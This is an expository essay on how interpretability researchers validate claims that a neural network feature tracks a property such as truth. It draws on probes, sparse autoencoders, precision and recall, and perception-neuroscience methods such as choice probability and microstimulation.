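# Validating claims about what a neural feature tracks: accuracy, behaviour and self-report

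## What it means to say that a feature tracks a property

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an artificial neural network. Much of the work concludes that a part of the network tracks some property, such as the truth of a statement, the mood of a text, or whether the current exchange is a test of the model rather than ordinary use. People would like to act on such claims. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give detecting deception as one reason for wanting to read a language model's beliefs from its internals. But "tracks" can refer to several different relations, and evidence for one does not necessarily establish the others.

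### Activations, features, probes and autoencoders

A language model is a network that predicts how a text continues. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The numbers that it computes at one layer for one input are its activations. Real models have thousands of them per token, but Herrmann and Levinstein explain the idea with a toy case that has only two, so that every statement becomes a dot on a plane. Suppose that the dots for true and for false statements form two long clouds lying side by side at a slant. Four of the dots, with invented numbers, might be these:

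| Statement | First number | Second number | 0.8 × first + 0.6 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Toronto is in Canada | −2.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Paris is in Canada | −1.6 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Toronto is in France | −5.2 | 3.6 | −2.0 |

The weighted sum in the last column separates the true statements from the false ones in all four cases, which neither number does alone. A false statement about Paris scores higher on the first number than a true one about Toronto, and a false statement about Toronto scores higher on the second than a true one about Paris. The weighted sum measures how far a dot lies along the direction in the plane that runs from the cloud of false statements to the cloud of true ones.

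Researchers call such a direction, or a single unit of the network, a feature, but they have not settled on a definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considers three definitions and leans towards defining features as properties to which any large enough network would devote a neuron. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define a feature as an interpretable property that neurons encode, and formally as a direction in activation space. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a feature's activation both to predict a concept and to causally affect how that concept appears in the model's behaviour. This definition assumes much of what validation is meant to establish. A more neutral definition is a unit or direction that someone claims tracks a property, where the claim may be wrong. Directions have become more popular than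 units because single units often respond to several unrelated things. The first number in the table, for example, rises with truth and falls with Toronto.

One way to find a feature is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical method. It records the activations at the last token of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and shifts them so that their average is zero. It then fits a logistic regression on 70 per cent of the statements and keeps the other 30 per cent for testing. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum s, like the one in the table, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s), so 2.0 becomes 0.88 and −2.0 becomes 0.12. Training adjusts the weights to bring these numbers close to the labels, 1 for true and 0 for false.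 The probe receives only the activations, not the sentence. If it succeeds on the test statements, the property is decodable.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels. Its first half turns the activations h into a list z of non-negative numbers, usually much longer than h, and its second half rebuilds the activations from z. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes this as z = E(h) and ĥ = D(z), with z ≥ 0. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and it fires when it is above zero.

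On the toy plane, an SAE might learn three features. One points along the truth direction and another points the opposite way. The third is at right angles to both, and it fires at strength 6 on the two Toronto statements and not at all on the two about Paris. A person or another model then labels each feature by looking at the inputs on which it fires. Both "Toronto" and "Canadian cities" would fit the third feature, and the four statements are not enough to decide between them. This ambiguity is a good reason to treat an SAE feature as a candidate for analysis that may not correspond to a concept, as *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) does.

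### Three things the claim can mean

At its weakest, "this feature tracks P" means that information about P is present. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) defines this condition as statistical dependence, meaning that the internal state and the property vary together, and not by chance. The claim that a feature tracks truth, for example, is false if the clouds of dots for true and false statements overlap completely, so that a dot's position doesn't help in guessing whether its statement is true.

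A failed probe does not prove that the network lacks information about a property. Baker and colleagues point out that the signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but a simple readout cannot extract it until the brain has processed them further. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, nevertheless insist on a simple readout, because success with a very complex one would reveal little about the network itself. A successful probe may also have found a different property that correlates with the intended one. Researchers testing a probe for truth have to use settled, uncontroversial statements, and Herrmann and Levinstein observe that the true ones are therefore also easy to verify online and widely believed.

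More often, people who speak of a truth feature mean that the system treats P as true. This is a different claim, because a network can carry information that it never uses. Li and colleagues give a minimal example in which a layer has two halves, one holds the information, and all later computation draws only on the other. A probe on that layer would score well, but the network would behave exactly as if the information were missing. For a state to count as belief-like, Herrmann and Levinstein require an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses, along with whatever else it has computed, to produce its output. In this sense, a system treats P as true if its later computation runs as it would need to run if P were the case, which does not require a mind.

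Activity and use are not quite enough to establish what a feature tracks. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes concepts from propositions, and propositions from the attitudes a system has to them. The concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a command to kill humans and also in a command not to. A complete proposition can be believed, adopted as a goal, or supposed for the sake of argument. To continue sensibly from the sentence "If Toronto were in France, its mayor would speak French," a model has to work with the idea that Toronto is in France without believing it. If a supposed belief feature fires as strongly there as on a plain assertion, it tracks which propositions are under consideration, and the claim that it tracks belief is false. The claim also fails if the feature is inactive for propositions that the model goes on to rely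 on.

The case where changing the feature changes nothing downstream is harder to judge. The feature could still be a copy of the model's judgement that reliably indicates it but that the model doesn't use. Then only the stronger claim, that the feature is the tag the model uses, would be false.

In some claims P is a state of the system itself, and confidence is the usual example. Chalmers uses the philosophers' term credence for degree of belief. If a forecaster's credence in rain is one in four and it rains, the forecaster has not misreported that credence. Likewise, facts about the outside world cannot show that a confidence feature is wrong. But the feature could be following something that usually goes with confidence, such as familiar wording. A question in familiar words that the model cannot answer would reveal this error.

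A probe's score does not by itself show what a feature tracks. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a score of 0.5 on a statement may mean that the model is unsure, or that the probe cannot tell true from false in that region of the activations. *Not One Belief* (2026), which follows models through conversations, distinguishes the probe's reading from the confidence the model states.

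These claims are easy to confuse. "This feature tracks whether the model is in a test" can mean that the feature tracks whether the exchange is in fact a test, or whether the model treats it as one. These can differ, because a model can fail to recognise a test or treat an ordinary exchange as one.

### The wrong capital

Suppose a language model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital, and it plans a trip to Sydney when a user wants to visit the national parliament, which is in Canberra. When a researcher gives it the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the feature labelled "truth" fires.

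The feature's activation did not match the facts about Australia, but it did match the model's judgement. These results are compatible because they concern different claims about what the feature tracks, and we cannot say whether the feature worked until we decide which claim we are testing. If the feature had not activated, it would have matched the facts but not the model's judgement.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) favours the second reading for truth probes and suggests that they may capture the model's own judgements. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that they may instead follow how coherent or likely a text is. The Sydney sentence is a weak test between these explanations because the mistake is common and the sentence sounds right. A sentence that states one of the model's mistaken judgements but reads oddly would be a better test.

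### Precision and recall

A feature's response to a single sentence is weak evidence of what it tracks, so researchers count its firings across many. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) treats each feature as a yes-or-no classifier and scores it by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the feature's firings that fall on the property. Recall is the share of the property's occurrences on which the feature fires. Each score is easy to inflate on its own, since a feature that fires on everything has perfect recall, and one that fires only once, correctly, has perfect precision. Even so, among the published evaluations surveyed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), some use recall, some use precision, and others use the F1 score, which combines the two.

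Both scores depend on what counts as an occurrence of the property. Take 200 statements about capitals, half of them true, and a model that makes some mistakes (the numbers are again invented):

| Kind of statement | Number | Feature fires on |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the model takes it to be true | 90 | 88 |
| True, but the model takes it to be false | 10 | 1 |
| False, but the model takes it to be true | 20 | 19 |
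| False, and the model takes it to be false | 80 | 2 |

The feature fires 110 times, and we can score the same firings against the facts or against the model's judgement. There are 100 true statements, and 89 of the firings fall on them, so precision against the facts is 89/110, or 0.81, and recall is 89/100, or 0.89. The model judges 110 statements to be true, and 107 of the firings fall on them, so precision and recall against its judgement are both 107/110, or 0.97.

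The difference comes entirely from the two middle rows, the disagreement cases, where the model's judgement does not match the facts. Without them, the feature fires 90 times, including on 88 of the 90 statements that are true and that the model judges to be true, and every score is 0.98 by either standard. A test made up only of facts the model knows well therefore cannot show whether the feature tracks the truth or the model's judgement, however many statements it contains.

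### Facts, behaviour and self-report

To fill in such a table, a researcher needs evidence from outside the feature. The facts come from an atlas or some other record, but no such record exists for a property like confidence. The behavioural evidence is what the model answers, what it relies on in later steps, and how its output changes when someone alters the feature. Researchers can improve this kind of evidence from people by paying them for accurate forecasts, but Herrmann and Levinstein note that a language model cannot receive the payment and may have no use for it.

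A self-report is a statement a model produces about its own condition, for instance that it is 90 per cent sure. Producing the statement is a form of behaviour, but unlike other behaviour, it makes a claim about the model that can be true or false. Self-report is therefore the most direct evidence about an inner state, but it needs checking.

Perception research is the obvious comparison because it combines all three kinds of evidence in one experiment. The experimenter sets the properties of a stimulus, and the subject acts on it and reports what they saw, which may not match the stimulus. The field's tools also have close counterparts in neural network research. For example, *Represented but misread* (2026) pairs the neuroscientist's decoding analysis with the linear probe in its glossary. The tools of perception research also include measures such as choice probability, which relates one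 neuron's activity to the subject's choices.

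## How perception research ties neurons to what a subject perceives

In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. One of its five propositions is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as those we have single words for. Another is that the faster such a neuron fires, the greater the certainty that its pattern is present. People make much the same two assumptions about an artificial network when they see a feature labelled "truth" fire strongly on a sentence and conclude that the model confidently takes the sentence to be true.

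Barlow's doctrine proposes what a neuron's activity means but not how to check it. The vision scientist Davida Teller addressed this problem in *Linking Propositions* (1984). Recordings from neurons support a conclusion about perception only with a further premise that links the two, and Teller wanted her colleagues to state these premises openly. One of the safer ones is that if two stimuli produce identical activity in the nervous system, the subject cannot tell them apart. For example, two lights made of different wavelengths look the same when each of the three kinds of cone in the eye responds equally to both. It follows that if a subject can tell two stimuli apart, the activity must differ somewhere. Stimuli that look the same may still produce different activity, however, because an early stage may register a difference that later stages discard. A much weaker premise is that if the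 curve of a neuron's responses looks like the curve of the subject's judgements, the neuron must explain the judgements.

### Seven criteria

The usual starting point is a tuning curve, which shows how a neuron's firing changes as the experimenter varies one property of the stimulus, such as its direction of motion. Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, point out that such selectivity does not by itself give the neuron a role in perception. They list seven criteria that a set of neurons should meet before anyone claims that it plays a critical role in a perceptual event:

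1. Researchers should measure and analyse the neurons' responses and the subject's responses in directly comparable ways. Otherwise a neuron can look better than the animal it belongs to merely because its score averages many presentations, while the animal has to answer after each one.
2. The neurons should respond differently to the stimuli that the subject has to tell apart, and they should do so during the task. This rules out neurons that carry no relevant information, or that carry it only when the animal is doing something else.
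3. These differences should be reliable enough to account for the subject's precision. If a subject can distinguish directions of motion 1° apart, and a group of neurons only directions 5° apart, the subject must be relying on other neurons.
4. When the stimulus stays the same, fluctuations in firing should predict the subject's judgement on each presentation. This rules out neurons that register the stimulus but have no connection with what the subject takes it to be.
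5. Interfering directly with the firing, for example with an electric current, should change the subject's perceptual responses. This rules out neurons whose activity accompanies the judgement without contributing to it.
6. The firing should not depend on the movement that the subject makes to answer. A neuron that helps to prepare leftward eye movements will predict every "left" answer, but only as long as the subject answers with the eyes.
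7. Removing some or all of the neurons, for a time or permanently, should impair perception measurably, however slightly or briefly. This rules out neurons that the subject can do without.

Parker and Newsome call the criteria idealised and expect confidence in a claim to grow as more of them are met. Comparing neurons' activity with the stimuli tests only the criteria about whether the neurons distinguish the stimuli and how reliably. The other criteria concern the subject's judgements and what produces them. Interfering with neurons and removing them have close counterparts in artificial networks, which researchers call steering and ablation.

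### Scoring a neuron as if it were a subject

Subjects and neurons are hard to measure in comparable terms because a subject gives answers, whereas a neuron produces a varying number of electrical impulses, or spikes. The solution starts from the psychometric function, a curve that shows how the probability of a given answer changes with the stimulus. Parker and Newsome's first example comes from a 1942 study in which three observers looked for weak flashes of light in darkness and judged each intensity 35 or 50 times. They sometimes saw and sometimes missed a flash of the same intensity, so the curve rises gradually from 0 to 100 per cent. A common measure of the threshold is the intensity at which an observer detects half of the flashes. A shallower slope means that the observer's judgements vary more.

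A neurometric function is the same kind of curve for a neuron. Hartline and colleagues made the first one in 1947 by recording from a single optic nerve fibre of a horseshoe crab. They counted a flash as detected if the fibre fired at least a fixed number of spikes. Suppose ten flashes of one intensity produce 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 spikes. The fibre detects nine of them if the criterion is one spike, seven if it is two, and four if it is three.

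A low criterion produces false alarms, because many neurons also fire when there is no stimulus. If the same fibre produces one spike in two of ten dark intervals and two spikes in a third, a criterion of one spike gives three false alarms, a criterion of two gives one, and a criterion of three gives none. Counting over too long an interval also adds background spikes to the count, while counting over too short an interval misses some of the response.

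The crab's curves had almost the same shape as those of the human observers. Such a resemblance proves little, since a crab's nerve fibre has no part in human sight, but the work did succeed in putting neurons and subjects on one scale.

Krug, Curnow and Parker (2016), in *Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions*, applied the method to a more demanding task. Two macaque monkeys watched two sheets of dots move across each other in opposite directions, which creates the impression of a transparent rotating cylinder. A slight offset between the images in the two eyes, called binocular disparity, placed one sheet in front of the other and so determined whether the cylinder turned clockwise or counterclockwise. After two seconds the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. Meanwhile an electrode recorded single neurons in V5/MT, an area of the visual cortex whose neurons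 respond to motion and depth. (V5 and MT are two names for the same area.)

For each size of disparity, Krug and colleagues compared a neuron's firing for the two rotations. From this they calculated how often an observer who saw only the firing could tell the rotations apart. They defined the neurometric threshold as the disparity at which this observer would be right 84 per cent of the time. In one monkey, the mean threshold was 0.012° for the neurons and 0.008° for the animal. In the other, the figures were 0.045° and 0.029°. On average, the neurons therefore needed about one and a half times as much disparity as the animal. Pooling a few neurons could close this gap if they do not all make the same errors.

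### Choice probability

A neuron can be precise enough to support a judgement and still be unrelated to it. To test for a relation, researchers keep the stimulus constant and check whether the neuron's firing varies with the subject's answer. When the disparity is zero, the cylinder has no correct direction of rotation, but it still appears to turn one way or the other, and the experimenters reward half of the answers at random. Any relation between the firing and the answer on these trials cannot come from the neuron's accuracy, because there is no correct answer to match. These trials therefore separate the subject's judgement from the facts more cleanly than statements that a model gets wrong do.

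Choice probability measures this relation. Take a neuron that fires most for upward motion, and suppose that a monkey judges six presentations of dots that have no overall direction. The neuron fires 12, 15 and 11 spikes before the three "up" answers and 10, 13 and 9 before the three "down" answers. We can compare every count from the first group with every count from the second:

| Spikes before "up" | More than 10? | More than 13? | More than 9? |
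|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | yes | no | yes |
| 15 | yes | yes | yes |
| 11 | yes | no | yes |

The "up" count is higher in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the choice probability is 7/9, or 0.78. (A tie would count as half.) A value of 0.5 means that the firing does not help predict the answer, and a value of 1 means that every "up" answer follows a higher count than every "down" answer. A value below 0.5 means that the neuron tends to fire more before the answer opposite to its preferred direction. Researchers usually describe this quantity as the area under the ROC curve, which plots an observer's correct "up" predictions against false ones as the criterion becomes more lenient.

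Six trials are too few to support any conclusion. There are 20 ways to divide the six counts into two groups of three, and 4 of them give a value of 0.78 or higher, so chance alone would produce such a value one time in five. Krug and colleagues required at least ten presentations of each ambiguous cylinder and tested each neuron's value against 10,000 random reassignments of its spike counts to the monkey's choices. They also discarded any experiment in which the monkey picked the same target on more than 80 per cent of the ambiguous trials, since a strong habit could distort the result.

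The choice probabilities they found were lower than in the toy example. The mean was 0.64 for 93 neurons when the dots moved along the neuron's preferred axis. It was 0.62 for 68 neurons when the dots moved along a different axis, although this reduced firing on the ambiguous trials to 55 per cent of its level for the preferred axis on average. Neurons with lower thresholds, which distinguished the rotations at smaller disparities, tended to have higher choice probabilities. The strength of a neuron's firing did not predict its choice probability.

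Some neurons behaved quite differently from these averages. One had a choice probability of 0.92 for the cylinder that matched its preferred motion poorly and 0.44, indistinguishable from chance, for the one that matched it well. The task was the same for both cylinders and the neuron responded selectively to the rotation of both, but its firing was related to the monkey's answers only for the poorly matched one. A test with that cylinder alone would have been misleading about the neuron.

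The measure does not transfer directly to a language model, because the model computes the same activations, apart from rounding differences, each time it processes the same text. A researcher would have to vary the input in a way that should be irrelevant, and then show that it is.

### What correlated neurons do to the measure

A high choice probability is not enough to show that a neuron helps to make the decision, as Parker (2013) explains in *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas*. A piece of cortex measuring 1 × 1 × 2 mm may contain 100,000 to 150,000 neurons. If they all fluctuated independently and each had a small share in the decision, almost all of them would have a choice probability very close to 0.5. Yet researchers who place an electrode among them regularly find neurons with values well above that. An earlier study of the cylinder task found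 an average of 0.67.

If the neurons were independent, only a few could be responsible for the decision, and the electrode would have to hit one of them by luck. Parker calculates that three independent neurons with a choice probability of 0.67 could predict more than 95 per cent of choices. His formula overstates the accuracy, because it counts a prediction as correct if the activity of any one of the three neurons matches the choice. If an observer instead adds up the neurons' activity, and that activity follows bell curves of equal width, the number of neurons needed is closer to thirty. His point still holds, since thirty neurons would be very hard to find among 100,000.

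The better explanation is that neurons fluctuate together. The correlation between pairs of neurons was measured at 0.15 to 0.18 during a motion task, and models that include correlations of this size allow for a pool of 50 to 100 neurons. But correlation also means that a neuron can have a high choice probability without contributing to the decision. Parker calls such a neuron an "innocent bystander". Suppose neuron A influences the decision and neuron B does not, but the two are connected. When A fires more than usual and tips the decision, B usually fires more too, so B's activity predicts the choice even though the animal would choose the same way without it.

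He demonstrates the effect in a simulation of 40 neurons with a correlation of 0.4. When he adds a choice signal to one neuron, it also appears in the other 39. The simulated correlation is more than twice as strong as the measured ones, so the effect in real cortex may well be smaller. A mathematical analysis by Haefner and colleagues, which Parker summarises, also supports the reading that, in large populations, a neuron's choice probability is mainly evidence about which other neurons it is connected to.

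Random variation in a sensory neuron may tip the decision, but an animal that already leans towards one answer may also send a signal back to the sensory neurons that favour it. Nienborg and Cumming investigated this by adding small, random changes in disparity to a two-second stimulus. If choice probability came only from early sensory noise, these changes should have affected the neurons and the choices in similar ways. They did not, which suggests that a signal from later stages also contributed.

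In another experiment Parker describes, he and his colleagues used patterns with opposite contrasts in the two eyes, so that a dot that is bright for one eye is dark for the other. Changing the disparity of such a pattern does not coherently change perceived depth, so a neuron that carries the percept should not respond to the change. Some V5/MT neurons with clear choice probabilities did respond. Parker concludes that choice probability is a minimum requirement, which makes a neuron only a candidate for a role in perception.

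### Stimulating the neurons

Electrical stimulation is a stronger test because the experimenter decides when the extra activity occurs. In microstimulation, a weak current through the electrode excites a small group of neurons around its tip. The effect can spread to connected neurons, so the method tests a site and its connections rather than one cell.

Cicmil, Cumming and colleagues (2015), in *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions*, stimulated V5/MT in two monkeys on a random half of the trials in the cylinder task. They expected the current to make the animal choose the stimulated neurons' preferred rotation more often, and it did so significantly at 28 of 48 sites. The sideways shift in the psychometric function gives the size of the effect in units of the stimulus. At one site, the current had the same effect on the monkey's answers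 as an extra 0.023° of disparity.

Stimulation has no measurable effect at many sites, even where the neurons distinguish the stimuli well. DeAngelis and Newsome (2004), in *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, found one reason. They stimulated 102 sites in three monkeys that were judging which way dots moved. All the sites were selective for direction, and some were also selective for disparity, which was irrelevant to the task. In two of the monkeys, stimulation strongly biased judgements at sites with weak disparity selectivity but had little or no effect where disparity selectivity was strong. At one weakly selective site, it had the same effect as moving an extra 38.7 per cent of the dots in the preferred direction.

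These two monkeys seem to have made little use of direction signals available in their visual cortex. In 571 other recordings, DeAngelis and Newsome found no relation between selectivity for disparity and selectivity for direction, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the disparity-selective sites carried poorer information about direction. They did not, however, measure full direction tuning curves at the stimulated sites. When one of the monkeys later judged depth instead of direction, stimulation had its largest effects at the sites with strong disparity selectivity, so a site's contribution depended on the task.

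The effect of stimulation also varied between monkeys. In the third monkey, stimulation influenced direction judgements whether or not the site was selective for disparity. This monkey could judge the direction when only 16.1 per cent of the dots moved together, while the others needed 21.5 and 22.8 per cent. DeAngelis and Newsome suggest that it may have done better because it drew on more of the available neurons.

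### Does stimulation change the percept or the decision?

The current changes the monkey's answers. It might do this by making the cylinder look different to the monkey, or by making the monkey more inclined to give one answer even though the cylinder looks the same. Either effect would shift the psychometric function sideways, so the shift alone cannot distinguish them.

Cicmil and colleagues found some indirect evidence by varying the reward. The monkeys received more fluid for a correct answer after a run of correct answers, and the large reward was twice the average small one. The same current at the same site had less effect when the available reward was large. The median effect of stimulation, as a fraction of the monkey's discrimination threshold, was 0.67 for large rewards and 0.88 for small ones.

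To interpret this, Cicmil and colleagues used a model in which evidence for the two rotations accumulates until it reaches one of two bounds. In the model, reward can improve performance by strengthening the visual signal or by moving the bounds further apart, so that noise has less influence. The visual and electrical signals merge before the evidence accumulates, so a change in the bounds would affect both equally and leave the shift unchanged. A stronger visual signal would reduce the relative weight of the current and shrink the shift, and the shift did shrink in the experiment. When the reward was large, sensitivity to the visual stimulus in the fitted model rose by 38 per cent in one monkey and by 80 per cent in the other, while the bounds moved closer together.

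This suggests that the current enters the process as sensory evidence, before the animal settles on an answer. The inference depends on the model's assumption that the sensory and accumulation stages are separate, which may not be true of a real brain. The monkeys might also have noticed the current and resisted it harder when the reward was large. Cicmil and colleagues tested this second possibility in one monkey by replacing the current with extra disparity in the picture. They turned the dots white to mark these trials clearly, and rewarded the monkey only for answers that ignored the added disparity. Even after 45,000 training trials, the added disparity still biased its answers, and the size of the reward made no significant difference to the bias. The monkey evidently did not resist a clearly marked disturbance harder when the reward was larger, so it is less likely to have done so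 for a current, which had no visual signal to mark it.

Stimulation might also push the animal towards a particular eye movement, which is a serious concern in areas closer to the control of action. Verhoef, Vogels and Janssen (2015), in *Effects of Microstimulation in the Anterior Intraparietal Area during Three-Dimensional Shape Categorization*, stimulated one such area at 60 sites in two monkeys. The monkeys looked left if a surface appeared convex and right if it appeared concave. In a second task, with the targets in the same places, they looked at whichever target came on first. A simple push to one side should have had the same effect in both tasks, but stimulating the same cells could affect behaviour differently in each.

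In one of these monkeys, both choices and reaction times depended on the preferred shape of the stimulated neurons, while in the other only reaction times did. In the first monkey, stimulation also tended to have larger effects at sites with higher choice probabilities. This is some evidence that choice probability can indicate where intervention will work, although it comes from only 16 sites in one monkey.

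These experiments make a simple response bias unlikely, but they do not settle what the monkey sees. The monkey can only choose between two targets, and it would choose the same one whether the cylinder looked different or looked the same while the evidence for one direction of rotation became stronger.

### Information that does not reach the judgement

Human subjects can say what they see, and brain imaging shows how far their reports may differ from the information in their visual cortex. The standard method is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. Researchers train a linear classifier on the pattern across voxels, just as others train a probe on a neural network's activations.

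In *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli* (2005), Haynes and Rees showed four people striped gratings that tilted left or right. Each grating alternated for 15 seconds with a mask that hid its orientation, appearing for 17 milliseconds at a time. The participants then indicated which tilt they thought they had seen, and were right 50.3 per cent of the time, which is chance. A classifier that used 100 voxels from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, correctly identified the tilt from a single brain image about 57 per cent of the time. With gratings that people could see clearly, it reached about 80 per cent.

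The result of 57 per cent was modest but above chance in each of the four participants, so V1 carried some information about the orientation that the participants could not use even for a forced guess. This confirms the claim that the pattern in V1 varies with the orientation of the stimulus, but counts against the claim that the pattern tracks the orientation the person perceives.

Comparing correct and incorrect answers is another way to separate the two claims. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, describe an experiment by Williams and colleagues in which people had to distinguish shapes while fMRI recorded their brain activity. The early visual areas contained the same amount of information about the shape's category whether the person answered correctly or not. In the lateral occipital cortex, a later area that responds to objects, the category could be decoded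 only on correct trials. This fits the idea that the later area supplies the information for the judgement, although inattention, for example, could reduce both the quality of that area's activity pattern and the person's accuracy.

A third result gives a reason not to assume that the region from which a property is best decoded is the one that represents it. Ritchie and colleagues report that Seymour and colleagues decoded the direction of motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 but only 65 per cent from V5/MT. Yet recordings from individual neurons suggest that MT is the more important region for direction, since most of its neurons respond selectively to it, compared with fewer than half in V1. One explanation is that responses to certain directions vary across V1 in a coarse pattern that voxels can pick up, while V5/MT has no such pattern.

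### The argument against the decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues use these results to argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that if researchers can decode some information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They find this inference in influential papers and reviews covering fMRI and other recording methods.

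The best argument for the dictum depends on the classifier being simple, for the same reason that Li and colleagues want simple probes. A single downstream neuron could compute roughly the same weighted sum of its inputs as a linear classifier does. Proponents infer that if the classifier can read the information, the rest of the brain can too.

Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier is still "greedy". It will use any combination of voxels that separates the experimental conditions, whether or not the brain uses that combination. Even for V1, where neurons are known to respond to orientation, researchers disagree about what makes orientation decodable with fMRI. It may be uneven sampling of neurons with different preferences, a large-scale bias in the map of the visual field, or activity at the edges of the stimulus. The classifier could succeed by using any of these, so its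 success does not show which information the brain relies on.

A failure to decode information from brain activity is not conclusive either. Dubois and colleagues compared recordings from individual neurons with fMRI in areas of the monkey brain that respond to faces. The neuron recordings contained clear information about whose face the monkey was viewing, but a classifier could not recover it from fMRI in the same area.

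Some of this criticism concerns the coarseness of fMRI and does not apply to artificial networks. A probe reads the same numbers that the next layer receives, whereas no neuron receives a voxel's value as input. But the objection that decoded information may go unused still applies, as in Li and colleagues' example of the layer with an unused half.

Ritchie and colleagues argue that a decoding result is stronger evidence when it also predicts behaviour, but that this is still not enough to show that a brain region represents what a subject perceives. The region may contain information that correlates with the information behind a judgement, while the judgement depends on a different region or on a later, transformed version of the information. Their example is again V1, whose activity can predict whether a person perceives a visual illusion, even though V1 mainly encodes simple properties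 such as brightness and orientation. They conclude that V1 influences later processing without representing what the person sees.

The general point is sound, and the "innocent bystander" neurons support it. The V1 example is less decisive because it assumes that researchers already know what V1 represents. Someone who thinks V1 also helps represent the illusion could treat the same prediction as evidence for that view.

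As a remedy, Ritchie and colleagues ask for a more detailed match between the brain and behaviour. Psychologists have long described perception with spaces in which similar things lie close together. They build such a space from people's similarity judgements and use distances within it to predict choices and reaction times. Ritchie and colleagues propose treating patterns of brain activity as points in a space too, and testing whether a psychological model that uses the distances between these points predicts what people do.

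One of their examples is a study by Sha and colleagues, who compared similarity ratings for pictures of animals and objects with the similarities between the brain's responses. The brain patterns that matched the ratings fit a gradual scale of animacy better than a sharp division into animate and inanimate. A classifier trained to separate the two categories could have succeeded with either arrangement, so its accuracy alone would not have distinguished them.

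If people judge a stimulus by comparing internal evidence with a boundary, the judgement should be easier when the evidence lies further from that boundary. Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues found that people did categorise objects faster when the corresponding brain pattern lay further from a classifier's boundary. This is a more demanding test than accuracy, since two classifiers could label every object correctly and still predict different objects to take longer.

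Ritchie and colleagues argue that in such cases the information must be in a usable format, because the format itself predicts the behaviour. They do not claim that the existing studies are enough to establish what a region represents. They also raise a problem that their argument does not resolve. A region that receives a faithful copy of the pattern behind a judgement would have the same distances between its points and would predict the same reaction times, even if nothing downstream ever used the copy. An experimenter would have to stimulate or silence the region to find out whether the judgement depends on it.

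## Whether accuracy or use decides what a feature represents

Whether an unused copy of a judgement represents anything depends on what makes a state represent something. Chalmers finds two principles behind many philosophical answers. According to an information principle, a state represents X if it correlates with X under the relevant conditions. According to a use principle, it represents X if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. The unused copy correlates with the judgement but drives nothing, so it represents the judgement only according to the information principle.

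Interpretability researchers rely on the same two standards. Under the accuracy standard, a claim about what a feature tracks is valid if the readout matches the facts. The behavioural standard requires the readout to match or drive what the system does.

### The case for accuracy

Some neurons in the visual system fire when an edge with a certain orientation appears. Scientists say these neurons represent edges, and the obvious reason is that their firing correlates with edges. It is hard to see what else could connect the two. A neuron that fired at random might still make the animal move, but nobody could learn from it whether an edge was there.

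A language model that answers thousands of questions correctly is unlikely to do so by luck. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that if the model has beliefs at all, their truth should help to explain this performance, just as true beliefs help people get what they want. A system can come to track the truth even when it is rewarded for something else, as humans did about many things while evolution rewarded reproduction. Sceptics who say that a language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts the next word confuse what training rewards with how the model earns the reward.

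The argument from success shows that something in the network depends on the facts, but not which state does. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) draws a more specific conclusion, that Llama-3-8B, a small language model, determines the truth of a statement in its early to middle processing steps. Its evidence is a linear classifier that Bürger and colleagues trained on activations from the model's layer 12. The classifier could tell with 94 per cent accuracy whether unambiguous statements were true. This inference applies the decoder's dictum to a language model. The score shows that layer 12 contains information that predicts truth, but "determines" also implies that the model reaches a verdict there, and that the verdict is about truth.

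The score also depends on how the researchers sorted the statements into true and false before training the probe, which they had to do because, as Chalmers points out, training a probe requires knowing the ground truth. The 94 per cent measures how well the activations fit the property they chose, but it cannot show that they chose the right one.

### The cow at night

Suppose that a farm robot has a camera and a neural network, and that one feature in the network fires whenever a horse is in view. One night it also fires at a cow. The natural description is that the robot mistook a cow for a horse. Here is the feature's record for 200 animals (with invented numbers):

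| Animal in view | Number | Feature fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Horse, by day or at night | 100 | 100 |
| Cow by day | 80 | 0 |
| Cow at night | 20 | 20 |

If the feature represents horses, its recall is 1 and its precision is 100/120, or 0.83. If it represents "horse or cow at night", both scores are 1. More data will not settle which it represents, since each further cow at night that activates the feature lowers the precision for "horse" and confirms the alternative.

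We can list everything that makes a feature fire, join the items with "or" and get a label that fits perfectly. If accuracy alone decided what a feature represents, this label would always be right, and no feature could misrepresent anything. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It also arises with the Sydney sentence, because a feature that fires on it could be a truth feature that misfires in this case, or a flawless detector of statements that are either true or commonly mistaken for true.

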